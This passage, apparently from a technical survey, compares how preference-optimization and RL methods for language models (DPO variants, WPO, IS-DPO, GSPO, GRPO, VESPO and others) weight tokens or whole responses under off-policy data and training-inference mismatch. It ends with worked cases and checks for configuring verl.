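For a thumbs-down, KTO reverses the sign inside σ. If the chosen response in the DPO example had a thumbs-up and z were 0.1, every token would get an upward push of about 0.025. The push is small when the log-ratio is far from z in either direction, so a very unlikely response has little influence even if users liked it. Like DPO, KTO uses the whole response as its unit and does not correct for the model that wrote it.

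TDPO (Token-level DPO), which Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, adds a term to the DPO margin that compares how far the model's next-token distributions have moved from the reference model's along the two responses. TDPO measures this movement at each prefix but still gives every token's log-ratio a weight of 1. Despite its name, it does not weight tokens by importance or correct for the logging policy.

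### Token weights in TIS-DPO

TIS-DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio by its own weight. Its name stands for "token-level importance sampling", but the weights do not correct for who wrote the data. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every prefix. They treat the real dataset as a sample from the wrong distribution and correct it toward this ideal one. The relationship between the two is

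ideal probability = real probability / w_t, where w_t = k × e^(μ_r r_t).

Here r_t is the token's reward, and k and μ_r are constants. The paper writes μ_r as μ, but it is unrelated to the logging policy. The importance ratio is therefore 1/w_t. It becomes w_t in the final loss because the derivation solves for the reward, as DPO's does. High-reward tokens in chosen responses and low-reward tokens in rejected ones get the largest weights.

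Since token rewards are unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate them from two extra models, one that favours good responses and one that favours bad ones. The estimate is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token. They limit this estimate, which keeps weights between 0.61 and 4.48 in chosen responses and between 0.22 and 1.65 in rejected ones. The ratio's denominator comes from the model that favours bad responses, so neither the logging policy nor the reference model determines the weight.

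They tried three ways to obtain the extra models and compared the results with those of other losses on a safety dataset. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. A separate classifier scored safety, and GPT-4 compared responses with those of the DPO model.

| Method | Safe responses | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.2% | |
| TDPO | 82.3% | 51.1% |
| KTO | 85.5% | 54.2% |
| TIS-DPO, one model with two opposite prompts | 80.1% | 48.9% |
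| TIS-DPO, two fine-tuned models | 93.6% | 66.7% |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models, one with labels swapped | 98.7% | 80.5% |

The source of the weights matters. In a test with LLaMA2-7B, the best version of TIS-DPO produced 96.7% safe responses. Setting every weight to 1 reduced this to 74.9%, about the same as DPO's 74.4%, and random weights reduced it to 21%. Removing the KL term that TIS-DPO shares with TDPO only lowered it to 95.3%. But the best version requires training two additional DPO models, so part of its advantage may come from the extra training. The LLaMA2 results also list identical safety and quality scores for TDPO and the prompt-based version on both datasets, which looks like a copying error, so the Mistral results are a safer comparison.

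Later methods also redistribute credit within a response. *GAW-PO (2026)* gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, so that training does not penalize tokens that would also be useful in good responses. *Se-DPO (2026)* reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change considerably during training, which makes weights fixed in advance increasingly outdated. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention (2026)* notes that many such methods need extra models, while others weight tokens only by their position. All of these weights address which tokens deserve credit, so even perfect weights could leave the data unrepresentative of the new model.

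### Weighting pairs toward the current model

WPO (Weighted Preference Optimization; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reweights old preference pairs to make them more like the current model's responses. If we generated pairs with the current model and kept only those already labeled in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w | x) × π(y_l | x). WPO therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response and treats the weights as constants.

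The product of the token probabilities would be tiny and highly variable, so WPO uses their geometric mean. By default, it also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that prefix. Otherwise, a response could get a low weight just because the model was uncertain about the prompt. The table compares these weights with the exact importance weights in the frozen-rice example.

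| Response | Exact weight | WPO, geometric mean only | WPO, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "Yes, anytime" | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| "Yes, promptly" | 3 | 0.77 | 1.19 |

WPO gives more weight to responses that the current model is likely to produce, but its weights don't depend on which model generated the logged responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that weighting by the current model's probability is a correct adjustment only if the logging policy was uniform. WPO's use of a geometric mean over tokens adds a further approximation.

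The weights nevertheless improved results in the original experiments. Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 63,000 pairs written by other models, then measured how often the trained model's responses beat GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusting for length.

| Loss | Without WPO weights | With WPO weights |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| IPO | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 21.9% |
| KTO | 14.9% | 21.1% |

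The DPO comparison is the most reliable because it averages five runs of each method. A Llama 3 model showed a similar gain, from 28.2% to 33.8%. The unweighted SimPO and KTO scores come from models that other researchers released, so differences in training could explain part of those gains.

It is less clear that WPO works by correcting the distribution. A correction for how the pairs were sampled would need the weights of both responses, but weighting by the rejected response alone did about as well as using both. Weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. The benefit may come mainly from putting less weight on making already unlikely responses even less likely.

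The gain was also inconsistent in later tests. Ackermann and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on summarization and chatbot tasks, using a large reward model as the judge. WPO did better in three of six settings, by up to 3.3 points, and worse in the other three, by up to 3.1 points. Five of the six settings had only one run per method.

### Weights with a denominator

IS-DPO uses the whole-response importance weights of both responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the DPO loss by

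[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] × [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)],

capped at a maximum. Without the cap, and if the reference model wrote the data, this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on new pairs from the current model. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but the text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.) The best cap in their summarization tests was about 2.7.

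With Llama-3.2-3B, IS-DPO did somewhat better than DPO. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, IS-DPO won 6.33% of comparisons and DPO won 5.81%, but χPO, which penalizes moving away from the reference more strongly, won 6.85%.

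These results do not isolate the effect of correcting the distribution. The models evaluated on AlpacaEval were trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, so the reference model was the wrong denominator for the importance weights. The weights also shrink during training. *From r to Q* shows that the average log-ratio on the reference model's own responses equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes more negative as the trained model moves away from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell, so old pairs had progressively less influence, and they compare the effect to early stopping.

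Ackermann and colleagues apply the same kind of pair weight to a reward model instead of to DPO. They train a policy with PPO, retrain the reward model on the original pairs with weights for the current policy, then continue PPO. In their experiments the logging policy is known, so the denominator is correct. But to limit variance, they raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007.

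With so little reweighting, other changes probably explain most of the improvement. In a summarization test with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries. Measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, with no reward-model correction, raised this to 67.5%. Adding the corrected reward model raised it to 68.6%, and another round of retraining to 71.7%. When the researchers varied the power between 0.001 and 0.03, the win rate ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, so the 1.1-point gain from first adding the corrected reward model could easily be noise.

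Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that training on fresh responses works well because those responses better match how people perceive the model's probabilities. They build this perceptual bias into DPO, KTO and GRPO. Using offline data, their versions matched training on fresh responses and ran up to six times faster, which suggests that offline data can be enough. Their method is not an importance-sampling correction, because it targets a perceived distribution rather than the model's actual one.

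Generating some new pairs may help more than reweighting old ones. In the WPO experiments with Mistral-7B, plain DPO reached 37.9% when trained on a dataset that included the model's own responses, compared with 24.4% for WPO trained on the old pairs. But GPT-4 Turbo also wrote some of the responses in the new dataset and chose the preferred ones, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the model's own responses.

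## Comparing the units in experiments

Most published comparisons favour whole-response or prefix methods over GRPO, but nearly all of them change the clipping rule along with the importance weight. The few experiments that vary the two separately suggest that clipping often has the larger effect.

### GSPO and GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model

In the best-known comparison, from the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with GSPO and GRPO separately. They split each batch of responses into four mini-batches and made one update per mini-batch, so the responses used for the last update came from a model three updates old. GSPO's clipping limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004. GRPO's were 0.8 and 1.27, which they say they tuned carefully.

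For the same compute and number of prompts, GSPO reached a higher training reward and higher scores on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. The paper shows these results as curves and does not report repeated runs. GSPO learned faster even though it clipped about a hundred times the share of tokens, and adjusting the clipping ranges did not close the gap in clipped share. The two algorithms differ in the weight, the unit that clipping removes and how strict the clipping is, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the results.

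The GRPO runs also needed a technique that the GSPO runs did not. Each update switched about 10% of the experts (subnetworks) used to process a response, because even a small change in the model's routing scores can change which experts are selected. A token's new probability then comes from partly different parameters, so its ratio can jump even if the update was small.

A geometric mean averages out these jumps. Suppose that expert changes add independent noise to each token's log ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Over 10,000 tokens, the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in ln w but only 0.0003 in the log of the geometric mean. Expert changes would therefore disturb the exact whole-response weight far more than they disturb any token ratio. The GSPO paper argues that the likelihood of the whole response does not fluctuate drastically, which is true only of the likelihood per token.

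Zheng and colleagues used routing replay to make GRPO converge. The training software records which experts the old model used for each token and reuses them when calculating the new model's probability, so both probabilities in the ratio come from the same subnetworks. This takes extra memory and communication, and the researchers say it can limit the model's capacity. GSPO trained stably without routing replay, which is a practical advantage whatever the reason for its faster learning.

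### Token ratios with routing replay

Five months later, Zheng and colleagues studied token-level training in much more detail, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They again trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, this time on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The team generated them in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit to make the training-inference mismatch large.

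The MiniRL algorithm multiplies each token's score by the token's ratio, capped at 5, and by the response's reward minus the group mean. It sums the results over tokens without dividing by response length. Clipping uses a separate ratio that compares the current model with the old one as run in the training software, so it measures staleness but not mismatch.

The first experiments used one update per batch, so there was no staleness and the token ratio corrected only the mismatch. MiniRL was the most stable version and scored highest on 90 competition problems. Dividing by length lowered the scores but left training stable. Removing the token ratio made training collapse quickly.

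The next experiments used two, four or eight updates per batch. With two or four, training collapsed early if the team removed either clipping or routing replay. They also compared two forms of replay. One reuses the experts that the training software picked with the old parameters, and the other reuses those that the generation software picked. The first worked better with two updates per batch, but it could not keep training stable with four or eight, where the second worked better. Both forms introduce a bias because the model would pick its own experts outside training, which may be why replay brought no benefit with one update per batch.

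These results are hard to reconcile with the GSPO paper's claim that GRPO's objective is "ill-posed" because it uses token ratios. Training with token ratios was stable on very long responses once the team added the right corrections. GRPO's earlier trouble may have come partly from the denominator of its ratios. The GSPO paper says the team typically recomputed the old probabilities with the training software, which leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. The later study found that this omission was enough to cause a collapse, at least with 8-bit generation. But that study did not include GSPO, so it does not show which algorithm is better when both have the corrections they need.

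### Separating the weight from the clipping

The most direct test is to remove the importance weight and keep the clipping rule. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for both token ratios and GSPO.

The token-ratio experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In one setting, the responses were between 8 and 23 updates old. With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the versions with and without the token ratio performed almost identically. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the limits to 0.4 and 3 sped up learning without making it less stable, except when all the training data came from the initial model. Raising the learning rate did not let GRPO with the narrower limits catch up, so the wider limits did more than allow larger steps.

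For GSPO, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on harder mathematics problems, with eight updates between copies of the model and clipping limits of 0.9994 and 1.0008. The learning curves with and without the importance weight mostly overlapped. They call the result preliminary, but it fits the earlier calculation that GSPO barely reweights the responses within its clipping range.

The result supports the view that GSPO works mainly by excluding responses. It does not test the exact whole-response weight, which could reach about 3,000 for a 10,000-token response within the same limits.

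Removing the token ratio made no difference on GSM8K but caused a collapse in the Qwen team's study. The Qwen experiment used only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and the token ratio was the only protection against a large mismatch. In the GSM8K experiment, clipping was active both with and without the token ratio. The token ratio therefore seems to matter more when it corrects numerical errors that clipping does not control than when it corrects for staleness from a few updates.

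Tests of prefix weights also show a large effect from clipping. Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems using Python code, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. They kept the other training settings the same for every method. The table shows average accuracy on four competitions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2% | 54.6% |
| GSPO | 47.7% | 55.5% |
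| CTPO with a fixed clipping range | | 55.7% |
| CTPO with a range that widens along the response | 51.4% | 58.8% |

With a fixed range, the prefix weight beat GSPO by only 0.2 points on the larger model. The widening range added 3.1 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 55.5% to 65.0%. GRPO outscored CTPO on HMMT 2025, another competition, by 51.5% to 48.0%.

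Cai and colleagues compared Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO) with ten other algorithms on Qwen3-8B-Base. They used responses of up to 20,000 tokens and made eight updates per batch. The table shows six of the methods, with each score averaged over four benchmarks.

| Method | Ratio | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| CISPO | Token | 30.5% | 51.3% |
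| DPPO | Token | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| RIPO | Token | 40.5% | 57.2% |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| TAPO | Geometric mean over the prefix | 41.0% | 58.6% |

Scores differ more among the token-level methods than between GRPO and GSPO. DPPO and RIPO, which replace GRPO's clipping with other ways of limiting updates, both beat GSPO, and RIPO came within half a point of TAPO on mathematics. If the unit of the ratio were the main cause of these differences, the token-level methods should have had similar scores.

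Cai and colleagues also compared four versions of TAPO that used the same weight but different clipping, so the clipping must account for the differences in training. Without clipping, training collapsed. A fixed range as wide as GRPO's was too loose for late tokens and made training unstable, while one as narrow as GSPO's was too tight for early tokens and slowed learning. Only the range that narrows along the response gave steady improvement.

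### Increasing the staleness

VESPO uses the exact whole-response weight w as its input, but it replaces clipping with a smooth function. Shen and colleagues derive the function by looking for a distribution Q that stays close to the old model, shifts toward responses that the new model favours, and avoids very large weights. In symbols, they minimize

KL(Q ‖ μ) − a × E_Q[ln w], subject to E_Q[w] ≤ C.

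The first term keeps Q near the old model. The second rewards Q for favouring responses with large w. Without the constraint, a = 0 would give the old model and a = 1 the new one. With the constraint, the solution is

Q ∝ μ × w^a × e^(−bw),

where b depends on how strict the constraint is. Rescaling the function so that a fresh response has a weight of 1 gives the VESPO weight described earlier, w^a × e^(b(1−w)). In practice, the researchers chose a and b by experiment. They use a = 2 and b = 3 for responses with positive advantages, and a = 3 and b = 2 for those with negative ones.

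| Exact weight w | VESPO weight, positive advantage | VESPO weight, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

VESPO therefore acts more like a filter for responses with w near 1 than like an importance weight. It gives a good response only 2% of its normal influence if the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write it. It also gives little influence to bad responses that the new model already avoids. Response length still matters. In the earlier example with a divergence of 0.001 per token, a typical 10,000-token response has a w of 0.007, so VESPO would give it about a thousandth of its normal influence if its advantage were positive.

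Shen and colleagues tested the effect of staleness by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems with 4 to 64 updates per batch. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks. SAPO applies a smooth function to each token ratio.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
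| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO did best at every level of staleness. GSPO was ahead of GRPO up to 16 updates and slightly behind it after that, so the table does not show that whole-response ratios tolerate staleness better in general.

Part of VESPO's lead may come from the other methods' lack of corrections such as routing replay. In a separate test, plain GRPO's training reward levelled off at about 0.60, and adding routing replay raised it. VESPO without replay only matched GRPO with replay. VESPO's lead was much smaller on models without a mixture-of-experts design. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it averaged 28.3%, compared with 26.8% for GRPO, and with Qwen3-8B-Base it tied with SAPO at 60.9%. When the researchers trained the 30B model on code, VESPO scored 63.0%, SAPO 61.8%, GRPO 60.9% and GSPO 59.7%.

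One experiment compared the exact weight w with its geometric mean inside VESPO. Training was stable with w but collapsed around step 350 when the researchers normalized the weight by length. This is weak evidence for the exact weight, because normalization also disables VESPO's filter. With a = 2 and b = 3, a geometric mean of 1.0005 gets a VESPO weight of 0.9995, so almost every response keeps its full influence however stale it is. A fair test would need a much steeper function for the normalized weight.

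### Dropping tokens or whole responses

FlashREINFORCE keeps the token ratio as the weight and drops whole responses when the two models disagree too much. For each token, Hu and colleagues compare the probability p from the generation software with the current model's probability q:

d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A token whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.50 has a d of 0.020. A response does not contribute to the update if its average d exceeds a threshold.

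The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a filter threshold of 0.001, applied either to the average over a response or to each token. This changed what the filter dropped while keeping the weight the same.

| Unit dropped | Training steps | AMC 2023, best to last | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 2,160 | 55.6% to 53.1% | 0.23 at the end |
| Token | 1,237 | 51.9% to 26.3% | Fell from 0.18 to 0.01 |

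Hu and colleagues explain that dropping a token does not change the prefixes of the tokens after it, which still come from the old model. But the same threshold is also much stricter for single tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45 has a d of 0.005, so the token filter drops it, while the response filter can keep it if the rest of the response has barely changed. The experiment would be more convincing if both filters had removed a similar share of the data.

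Another test compared training with and without the response filter, using token ratios in both cases. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on responses of up to 8,192 tokens that were about four updates old. After about 5,900 updates, the average AIME score was 33.7% with the filter and 30.6% without it. The unfiltered run levelled off only after about 4,000 updates. Shorter experiments, such as the 750-step TAPO comparison, could miss such an effect.

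Clipping limits that work in one system may not work in another. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues tried limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric mean. These limits are wider than those in the GSPO paper, yet they excluded up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

### Removing the training-inference mismatch

Comparisons of units can also mislead if numerical errors affect some methods more than others. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeXact, generation software whose token probabilities exactly match those of the training software, and compares it with vLLM, a widely used program for generating text.

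The first experiment used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so there was no staleness. Qwen3-30B-A3B's training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with VeXact. Only the generation software differed, so the mismatch alone was enough to ruin training.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which makes several updates per batch:

| Generation software | Old probabilities in the ratio | Training reward |
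|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same in both programs | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed by the training software | Fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, then collapsed to near 0 |
| vLLM | Recorded during generation | Fell to about 0.4 |

Recording the probabilities gave the correct denominator and avoided the complete collapse, but it did not prevent a large decline. Zhong and colleagues think the updates improved the model as the training software ran it, but not what the generation software produced. In a short test on GSM8K, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantages, compared with none when using VeXact.

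The Qwen team's token-ratio runs were stable despite a deliberately large mismatch, so this decline is not inevitable. The results may differ because MiniRL left the mismatch out of its clipping ratio, while GRPO with recorded probabilities used one ratio for both weighting and clipping. Zhong and colleagues also tested existing corrections for the mismatch, including truncating importance weights and discarding samples, and found a combination that closely tracked the VeXact run.

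The VeXact results make the other comparisons harder to interpret. A method that averages over tokens or drops whole responses may do well because it tolerates numerical errors, rather than because the reward applies to the whole response. Repeating the GSPO and GRPO comparison with matching software would help separate these explanations.

### How far the results apply

None of these studies compared token ratios with exact whole-response weights while holding the strictness of clipping constant. The results vary between research groups. With Qwen3-8B-Base and eight updates per batch, GSPO beat GRPO by 7.4 points in the TAPO paper and by 1.8 points in the VESPO paper. In the FSPO experiments, GRPO slightly outperformed GSPO on the 8B model. CISPO beat GRPO on mathematics by 2.8 points in the TAPO paper but lost to it by 8.3 points in the VESPO paper, which used a larger mixture-of-experts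 model. Differences in data, software and settings seem to matter at least as much as the choice of unit.

Chance probably accounts for some of the smaller gaps. One problem on an AIME test is worth 3.3 points. Sampling 32 answers per problem makes a trained model's score more precise, but it does not show how much retraining would change the score. Zhong and colleagues repeated their GRPO experiment with other random seeds, but most comparisons appear to rely on one run per method. The TAPO and VESPO papers also report each method's best checkpoint, which can hide a later collapse.

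Almost all the experiments used automatic checks of mathematics answers or code as rewards. One exception used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text environment. When Hu and colleagues removed both the token ratio and the response filter, the success rate on familiar tasks after 40 steps was 35.0%, compared with 81.0% with both in place. This shows that some control is important for such tasks, but not whether the ratio or the filter made the difference.

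Old chat logs with human ratings are a much harder case than the VESPO experiments, where the responses came from a recent copy of the same model even with 64 updates per batch. A company's log may come from a different model, and the two models may assign substantially different probabilities to the same responses before training starts. In the test on Chatbot Arena prompts, changing only the system prompt reduced the effective sample size to 0.6% of the log.

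Clipping would also behave differently on such a log. In the experiments, most ratios start close to 1 and move away as the model changes. On old responses from another model, the average log ratio is negative from the start, because the model that wrote them tends to give them higher probability than the new model does. If the average is −0.05 per token, the typical geometric mean is about 0.95. GSPO's lower limit of 0.9997 would then exclude almost every thumbs-down response, while nearly all thumbs-up responses would remain, with weights of about 0.95. The model would mostly learn to imitate the responses that users liked.

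The closest experiment to a fixed log is the GSM8K test in which the initial model generated all the data. Yao and colleagues found a tradeoff between learning speed and stability that none of their clipping ranges avoided. But training began from the same model that generated the data, so the importance ratios still started at 1.

Chat logs also tend to have only one response per prompt, which rules out subtracting a group mean, though this may be less of a problem. Hu and colleagues compared subtracting the batch mean, with one response to each of 128 prompts, to subtracting the group mean, with four responses to each of 32 prompts. Average AIME scores differed by less than half a point. However, every reward came from automatically checking a mathematics answer. Human ratings depend on which users choose to rate and how strict they are, and subtracting a batch mean would treat a harsh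 user's thumbs-down the same as a generous user's.

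## Choosing the unit and checking that it works

The choice of unit depends first on what the weights are for. In evaluation, no later step corrects an error in the reported average, so the report needs to either use whole-response weights or state the bias explicitly. A training step only has to move the model in roughly the right direction, and the updated model usually generates the next batch, so token ratios are acceptable when the step is small. Training on a fixed log is riskier because there are no new responses to reveal a mistake.

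### A procedure

1. Decide whether the result will be a number to report or an update to a model.
2. Note when each reward arrives, because its weight needs the ratios of all the tokens up to that point.
3. Measure the response length T and the per-token chi-squared divergence δ. To estimate δ, average ρ_t² over the logged tokens and subtract 1. The effective sample size, as a share of the log, is then about e^(−Tδ). Repeat the calculation for the longest responses, which have the most variable weights.
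4. Pick the unit. For evaluation, use the whole-response weight if enough effective responses remain, and otherwise generate and grade fresh responses. For training, the whole-response weight is practical when Tδ is well below 1. Above that, use token ratios and keep the responses as fresh as possible.
5. Pick a cap or a filter before looking at the result, and record how many responses it affects.
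6. Run the checks described below.

Step 3 requires the token probabilities that the generation software recorded. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) argue in the draft *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* that importance weighting still applies when several versions of the model write parts of one response, if that response gets its own logging policy. In practice, each token's denominator is the probability recorded when that token was written.

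### Two worked cases

In the first case, a company has 5,000 chat replies of 80 tokens, each with one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and wants to report how a slightly changed model would score. In the second, a team is training a model on 8,000-token reasoning traces generated by a checkpoint several updates old, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The divergences are invented, but the one for the traces is close to the value Mao and colleagues measured in training.

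| | Chat replies | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, T | 80 | 8,000 |
| Divergence per token, δ | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total, Tδ | 0.16 | 8 |
| Second moment of w, (1 + δ)^T | 1.17 | about 2,970 |
| Effective share of the log | 85% | 0.03% |
| Share of total weight in the heaviest 1% of responses | 2.7% | 69% |

The chat model has changed twice as much per token, but its replies are so short that the exact whole-response weight adds little variance. The 5,000 replies have an effective sample size of about 4,260. If 70% of replies get a thumbs-up and the ratings are unrelated to the weights, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for an unweighted average. The company should use the whole-response weight. Almost no reply's weight would reach the √n cap that Ionides recommends.

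A cap of 2 would lower the average weight to 0.991 and bias the score by up to 0.9 points, about as much as the standard error. The geometric mean would be worse because its standard deviation is only 0.5%, so the company would in effect report the old model's score.

The exact weight is unusable for the traces because a batch of 1,000 contains less than one effective response. Token ratios have a second moment of 1.001, so the team should use them for its update, probably with a cap on each ratio and a filter on whole responses. But Tδ is 8, far beyond the range where the first-order approximation is reliable, so the choice depends on the experiments with long responses. Shortening the gap between checkpoints would help more than any cap on the ratios.

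Suppose the second team also wants to report the new model's accuracy. If half the answers are correct, a standard error of one percentage point would require about 15 million old traces with exact weights, or 2,500 fresh traces. The team should generate fresh traces, especially since a program can grade them. If it reports a token-weighted number anyway, it should say that the number is not an estimate of the new model's accuracy.

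### The options in verl

verl, the open-source training library mentioned earlier, has the most detailed published guide to these choices. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, gives the settings, and a companion document gives the mathematics. The main options are as follows.

| Option | Effect | Suggested limits | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token weight | Caps each token's ratio | 1.5 to 5 | Moderate staleness |
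| Whole-response weight | Caps the product w | 2 to 10 | Short replies, or old but clean data |
| Whole-response weight with rejection | Also drops responses with extreme w | 0.5 and 2 | Severe mismatch with faulty extreme responses |
| Geometric-mean filter | Drops a response if w^(1/T) leaves a range | 0.999 and 1.001 | Long responses |
| K3 filter | Drops a response if its average of ρ_t − 1 − ln ρ_t is too high | 0.001 to 0.01 | Small divergences |

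The default cap is 2 for both kinds of weight. The filters can run alone or with token weights, and Li recommends using both for long responses. Li also suggests logging the measurements first without correcting anything, then adding a filter if many responses are extreme, and only then turning on the weights.

Some of this advice follows from theory, including using recorded probabilities and balancing bias against variance when choosing the unit. Theory also requires treating the weight as a constant when the loss multiplies it by the log-probability.

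The numerical limits, such as a cap of 2 or a tolerance of 0.001, come from experience rather than from a theorem. Li reports that validating the ready-made configurations took tens of thousands of GPU hours, but gives no results comparing different limits. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* calls such thresholds "largely ad hoc" when there is no mismatch-free run to calibrate them against.

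Capping biases the whole-response weight, although Li's summary table lists the capped version as "unbiased". Li and Liu (2025) attribute zero bias only to the uncapped weight. For the reasoning traces, a cap of 2 reduces the average weight from 1 to about 0.22, so a model that solved every problem would get an estimated accuracy of about 22%.

The selection rules can also conflict. Li recommends whole-response weights for severe mismatch, such as old data in a replay buffer, but a geometric-mean filter for long responses. A buffer of old reasoning traces can have both severe mismatch and long responses. Based on the variance calculation, the filter is the better choice in that case, because severe mismatch over thousands of tokens makes w unusable.

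Under the normal approximation used earlier, the geometric-mean range of 0.999 to 1.001 would exclude about 8% of the reasoning traces and 84% of the chat replies, even though the chat replies have good whole-response weights.

Other training libraries use the same names for different calculations. SWIFT's documentation page *Training-Inference-Mismatch* defines the "sequence-level" weight as the geometric mean of the token ratios, and its default threshold is also 2. In verl, that setting limits w itself to 2. A 100-token response in SWIFT would reach the threshold only at a w of about 10^30, so the threshold would almost never apply.

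XTuner's *Rollout Importance Sampling (IS) Helper Module* offers both the product and the geometric mean, but its truncation also raises small weights to a lower limit. With limits of 0.5 and 2, a typical reasoning trace would get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.018. A useful check before relying on a setting is to calculate the weight of one short response by hand and compare it with the software's output.

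### Checks and signs of failure

Exact weights average 1 under the logging policy. For the 5,000 chat replies, the standard error of the mean weight is 0.006, so a mean outside about 0.98 to 1.02 points to a mistake in the log or the code. For 1,000 reasoning traces, the standard error is 1.7, so the mean is almost useless for detecting such mistakes.

The mean has to be calculated before the weights are capped. verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) calculates it afterwards. Li's example code warns if the mean is below 0.5 or above 2, but the default cap of 2 keeps the mean from exceeding 2, so the upper warning never appears. The lower warning would appear for the reasoning traces even if every recorded probability were correct, because the cap alone brings the mean down to 0.22.

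A simple test for recording errors is to score the log with the model that produced it, which should make every ratio 1. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, this test revealed the discrepancy in the recomputed probabilities.

Even this test can miss a mistake in the sampling settings. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment in which the generation software recorded its probabilities before applying the temperature, and the training software calculated them without a temperature. The ratios therefore did not reflect the temperature's effect on sampling.

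A second test catches errors of this kind by comparing weighted averages from the log with measurements on fresh responses from the new model. It can use anything that is easy to measure, such as length or the share of refusals. If the weighted average length is 80 tokens but the new model's responses average 110, there is no reason to trust the weighted ratings.

Useful measures of whether a few responses dominate are the effective sample size, the largest single weight and the share of total weight in the top 1% of responses. Li's example code warns when the effective sample size is below 30% or the standard deviation of the weights is above 1. verl calculates both after capping the weights, which can hide most of the problem. For the reasoning traces, the effective sample size is about 16% with capped weights and 0.03% with exact weights.

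The example code also warns when the KL divergence per token exceeds 0.1 or the token-level chi-squared divergence exceeds 1. These limits are far too loose for whole-response weights. At a token-level chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the code would give no warning, but the whole-response weights for an 80-token reply would have a second moment of about 50 and an effective sample size of 2%.

**Weights that track length.** It is normal for the logarithm of w to fall as responses get longer. Among responses of similar length, the average of w should equal the ratio of how often the new model writes responses of that length to how often the old model does. A cap or filter that affects some lengths more than others is a warning sign. It can be found by sorting the responses by length and comparing the average weight before and after capping, along with the share of responses discarded. In the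 two cases, a cap of 2 leaves chat replies with 99% of their total weight and reasoning traces with 22%.

The mismatch between generation and training software can change during training, so one measurement at the start is not enough. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) find in *AIS* that the mismatch from low-precision generation varies over a run. *Beyond Precision* reports that gradient noise and mismatch rise together as training proceeds.

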